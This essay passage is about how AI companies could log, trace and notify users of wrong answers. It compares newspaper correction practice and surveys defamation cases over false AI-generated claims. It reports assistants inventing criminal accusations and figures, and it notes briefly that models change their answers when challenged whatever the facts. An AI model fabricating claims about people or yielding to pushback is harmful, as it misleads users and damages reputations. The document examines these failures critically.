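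Anthropic's report on three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 also estimated how many people a fault had reached. One bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Newspapers can't estimate how many readers noticed a sentence, let alone how many relied on it.

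Neither report replaces a record of ordinary corrections. In *‘There’s No Problem!’ Newsrooms in Denial About Rampant Errors*, Rosenberg (2011) describes a "ladder of transparency" for newsrooms. On the bottom rung, journalists fix the mistakes they learn about and record each fix. On higher rungs, they invite reports of errors, then explain their decisions in disputed cases, and finally let a neutral outsider keep the record. Rosenberg, whose project MediaBugs collected error reports from the public, found that most newsrooms had not reached the bottom rung. A company that explains one spectacular failure but doesn't log its smaller fixes hasn't reached it either.

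A log entry for the invented water story could be short: "From June 3 to July 9, our assistant told about 10,000 people that household filters halve nitrate. The study found this only for filters less than six months old. Our search tool had used a summary that left out this condition."

### From one report to 10,000 people

To write that entry, the company needs to know how many people received the wrong answer, which requires a system that starts with one report and finds everyone else who received it. The table follows the 10,000 misled parents through six steps. All the numbers are invented.

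| Step | What happens | Misled parents who learn of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | 20 parents and one chemist report the answer | 0 |
| Confirm the error | A reviewer compares the answer with the study and replies to all 21 | 20 |
| Find similar answers | The company still has 7,500 of the 10,000 conversations, and its search finds 6,000 of them | 0 |
| Fix the cause | 9,500 of the next 10,000 parents get the right answer | 0 |
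| Log it publicly | 2,000 people read the entry, mostly researchers and journalists | 100 |
| Notify those affected | Half of the 6,000 parents open the message | 3,000 |

Fixing the cause helps only later users, so the misled parents depend almost entirely on the message, which reaches 30% of them (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5). Companies already have feedback buttons for the first step, but handling the reports is the expensive part.

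The reviewer should open the study rather than ask the model whether it was wrong, because models often change their answers when challenged, whether or not the user is right. If an assistant gave a million news answers a day and users reported one in a thousand, reviewers who spent 15 minutes on each report would need 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. That is substantial work, but far less than the 4,000 or more shifts needed to check every answer beforehand.

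Finding similar answers is harder than searching for a phrase, because the assistant worded each one differently. Another model would have to compare their meaning, and it would make mistakes. If it also flagged 500 answers that did include the six-month condition, a message telling those parents that their answer was wrong would itself be an error. A safer message would state the fact: "You asked about water filters. The study found that they halve nitrate only in their first six months." This wording also gives misled parents a correct belief to replace the false one.

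The company would have to reserve correction notices for errors that could affect someone's health, money, vote or legal rights, because people who get a notice about every minor error, such as a wrong date for a battle, will soon stop opening them.

### Notifying users without keeping everything

To warn parents in August about a wrong answer they received in June, the company must have kept their conversations and must search them. Both steps are intrusive, because a conversation about a baby's bottles may also contain a diagnosis or an address. Hackers can steal stored conversations, and a court can order the company to hand them over. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and the obligation ended that September.

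Protecting privacy also makes errors harder to trace. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the three bugs that limiting engineers' access to conversations had slowed the investigation. If a company deletes everything after 30 days and the chemist complains on day 60, the company can no longer notify any of the 6,000 parents.

Companies could reduce the conflict in several ways, none of them perfect:

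- **Keep a receipt.** The company deletes the conversation but keeps the account name and the addresses of the pages the assistant used. If one of the pages turns out to be wrong, it messages everyone whose answer drew on it. The receipt still reveals that somebody asked about nitrate, and it misses answers that the model wrote from memory.
- **Search on the user's device.** The company sends its whole list of corrections to every phone, and the app compares them with the conversations saved there. The company never learns who had a match. This fails for people who delete their history or use the assistant without an account.
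- **Ask permission.** Users choose whether the company may keep and search their conversations for corrections. If 20% agree, the message in the example would reach about 800 parents instead of 3,000.

Searching on the device looks like the best default, because it doesn't require the company to hold anything extra. With any method, a notice on a shared family tablet about last month's question on abortion or debt could do more harm than the original error. The notice should therefore appear only when the user opens the assistant, or say only that a correction is waiting.

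### Someone to hear the complaint

When a newspaper rejects a complaint, the reader can sometimes take it to a public editor or ombudsman, whom the paper pays to investigate its own work. Rosenberg notes that at some papers this person explains publicly why the editors did or didn't correct something. The *New York Times* created the job in 2003, after the Jayson Blair scandal, and abolished it in 2017, when its publisher argued that readers on the internet had collectively become the watchdog.

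Ombudsmen can question reporters and embarrass editors, but they usually can't order a correction, and the newspaper can abolish the post. There is little evidence on whether papers with an ombudsman make fewer errors. An ombudsman can at least expose a failing complaints system, as the one at the *Washington Post* did.

Court records from Munich show in unusual detail how Google handled a complaint about an AI answer. In January 2026, its AI Overviews answered a search about a German publishing house and fraud by saying that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and linking it to companies it had no connection with. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online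 form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar answer. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Google got a letter from lawyers about a named company. A parent with a doubt about filters would probably get less attention. But a complaints desk can't believe everyone who writes in, because some people will complain about true answers. According to PPC Land, German businesses have systematically used EU rules to remove online reviews.

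An ombudsman for an assistant couldn't read every complaint, but each month could take a random 200 that the company had rejected, check them against the sources and publish how many it should have upheld. The ombudsman should also sample complaints that the company upheld, to see whether it had removed accurate criticism. A fixed term and a contract that lets the ombudsman publish without approval would make the job harder to abolish quietly.

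### Review by an outside body

British newspapers show how a complaints body set up by the industry it oversees can fail. The publishers funded the Press Complaints Commission, which in 2009 reported no new evidence that the *News of the World* had misled it about phone hacking. It had to withdraw the report two years later, and it closed in 2014. Its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, can order a member paper to print a correction and can decide where it appears, a power most ombudsmen lack. It can also fine a paper up to £1 million, but it fined no one in its first ten years. Membership is voluntary, and the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have not joined.

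No press council rules on complaints about AI answers. Outside audits exist, but they estimate how often an assistant is wrong rather than decide whether one person's complaint is justified. Full Fact, which runs one of these audits, argues that the auditors must not work for the companies. It notes that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement that companies should accept independent auditors with access to their systems.

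Daily tests like Full Fact's can show that an answer changed, but not who received the earlier version or whether the company told them. An auditor with access to the company's records could draw 100 confirmed errors from them, then check whether each had reached the public log and how many affected users had received a message. The auditor would need to see counts and a sample of conversations from users who had agreed, but not every user's history.

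Outside organisations already keep logs of AI incidents, but these logs can contain errors too, so they need an editor and a way to report errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its entry *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary states as fact that Google's Bard chatbot made false accusations of sexual assault against the activist Robby Starbuck, although the next paragraph adds "allegedly". According to the court, the accusations in the lawsuit date from August 2025 or later, well after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

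### Defamation suits

Starbuck's lawsuit is for defamation, the only one of these safeguards that can force a company to pay. Defamation suits have a mixed record against the press. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and few can. Even when a suit leads to compensation, the audience may not be told about the error. Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 over false claims about the 2020 election, but the settlement didn't require Fox to correct them on air.

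Defamation law also covers only statements that damage someone's reputation, and the cases so far mostly concern invented accusations of crime and fraud. The parents in the water story couldn't sue for defamation, because the answer about filters didn't damage anyone's reputation.

| Case | Court and latest known ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia, May 2025 | OpenAI won |
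| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Federal court in Minnesota, January 2026 | Returned to state court, with no decision on the claim itself |
| Two publishers v. Google | Munich, May 2026 | Google must not repeat most of the disputed statements |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware, July 2026 | The case may proceed |
| Keene v. Google | Federal court in Illinois, September 2026 | Most of the case may proceed |

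In a Georgia defamation case, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a legal complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken this for fact. The journalist had seen several warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

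Search users are in a different position, according to the judge in the Keene case. James Keene, a former FBI informant, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that somebody who searches for a man's net worth wants facts. Google pointed out that its answers linked to a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false claims. The judge replied that a link to correct information doesn't undo a defamatory statement. The question of whether users also saw a disclaimer has been left for later in both this case and Starbuck's.

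Walters also lost because he couldn't prove that OpenAI was at fault. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for every hallucination. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

Starbuck and Keene are trying to fill that gap by showing that they complained. According to Starbuck's account in the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he raised false answers publicly with Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee who had tried to help him wrote that she had failed and had resigned. He says he then wrote to Google in July and August 2025, that its legal department received both letters, and that all 22 statements he is suing over came after them. The judge held that if the letters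 identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible could have acted but didn't, this could be evidence of actual malice.

That falls well short of a finding against Google, because at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be reasonably conceivable, and the judge hadn't seen the letters. To win, Starbuck must prove by clear and convincing evidence what particular people at Google knew. For now, the judge also accepted a Google chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people, though the chatbot could easily have invented that number, as it invented criminal records.

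Keene alleges that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time. One disputed answer, from June 2025, stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the same claim appeared again on June 15, 2026. If so, apologising and changing the answer did not fix the cause. Keene, too, must prove actual malice.

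Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) rejected Google's argument that there was no longer a risk of repetition because its answers about the publishers had changed by the time of the hearing. The algorithm could produce the old claims again, and Google hadn't signed a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them. The judges treated the AI overview as Google's own statement. They considered whether Google had to check it only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations, because Google could compare the overview with the pages it cited.

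The publishers asked for an injunction, not damages, and each breach of it could cost Google up to €250,000. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling is preliminary and that Google said it would appeal. Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view. It decided that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling.

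No American court had awarded damages in a chatbot defamation case by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, and none of the later rulings in the table did so. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, may have the best chance of winning them. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results the false claim that it had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general, as PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports. A company that is not a public figure would probably need to prove only negligence, and cancelled contracts are the kind of loss that Walters couldn't show.

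If ignoring a complaint is evidence of malice, a company has a strong reason to read complaints and act on them. But the easiest way to act may be to stop answering questions about whether a business is honest, which would also protect dishonest businesses. The law firm Grünecker warns that treating every answer as the company's own statement could make companies overcautious in this way.

Many American states limit the damages a newspaper owes if it promptly retracts a false statement. A similar rule for assistants would be a partial solution. It could limit damages for a company that fixed the cause of an error, tested the fix with reworded questions and notified the users it could trace. Changing the text of one answer should not be enough, because the assistant's next search may bring back the false claim.

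### What needs a law

An AI company could start most of these safeguards immediately. It needs nobody's permission to publish a log, have people review complaints, send correction messages, hire an ombudsman or sign a contract with an outside auditor. But because these measures are voluntary, the company can also end them, as the *New York Times* did with its public editor, or leave them half finished.

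Only law can give victims compensation, stop a company from repeating a false claim, or make an unwilling company admit auditors and obey a complaints body. Existing law covers some of this. People in the EU can demand the correction of false personal data, although the Munich judges noted that data protection law doesn't help companies, and that under the EU's AI Act an injured party can only complain to a regulator. A new law could add the protection for prompt corrections. It could also forbid companies from using conversations for advertising or training if they were kept so that users could be sent corrections. Without such a limit, users would have good reason to refuse permission to keep their conversations, and few would receive the corrections.

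The public log is the best place to start because it requires no stored conversations and adds little work beyond the review that a serious complaints desk already has to do. It would also let outsiders catch a bad fix. If the log listed the filter answer as corrected on July 10, the chemist could ask the question again on July 11.
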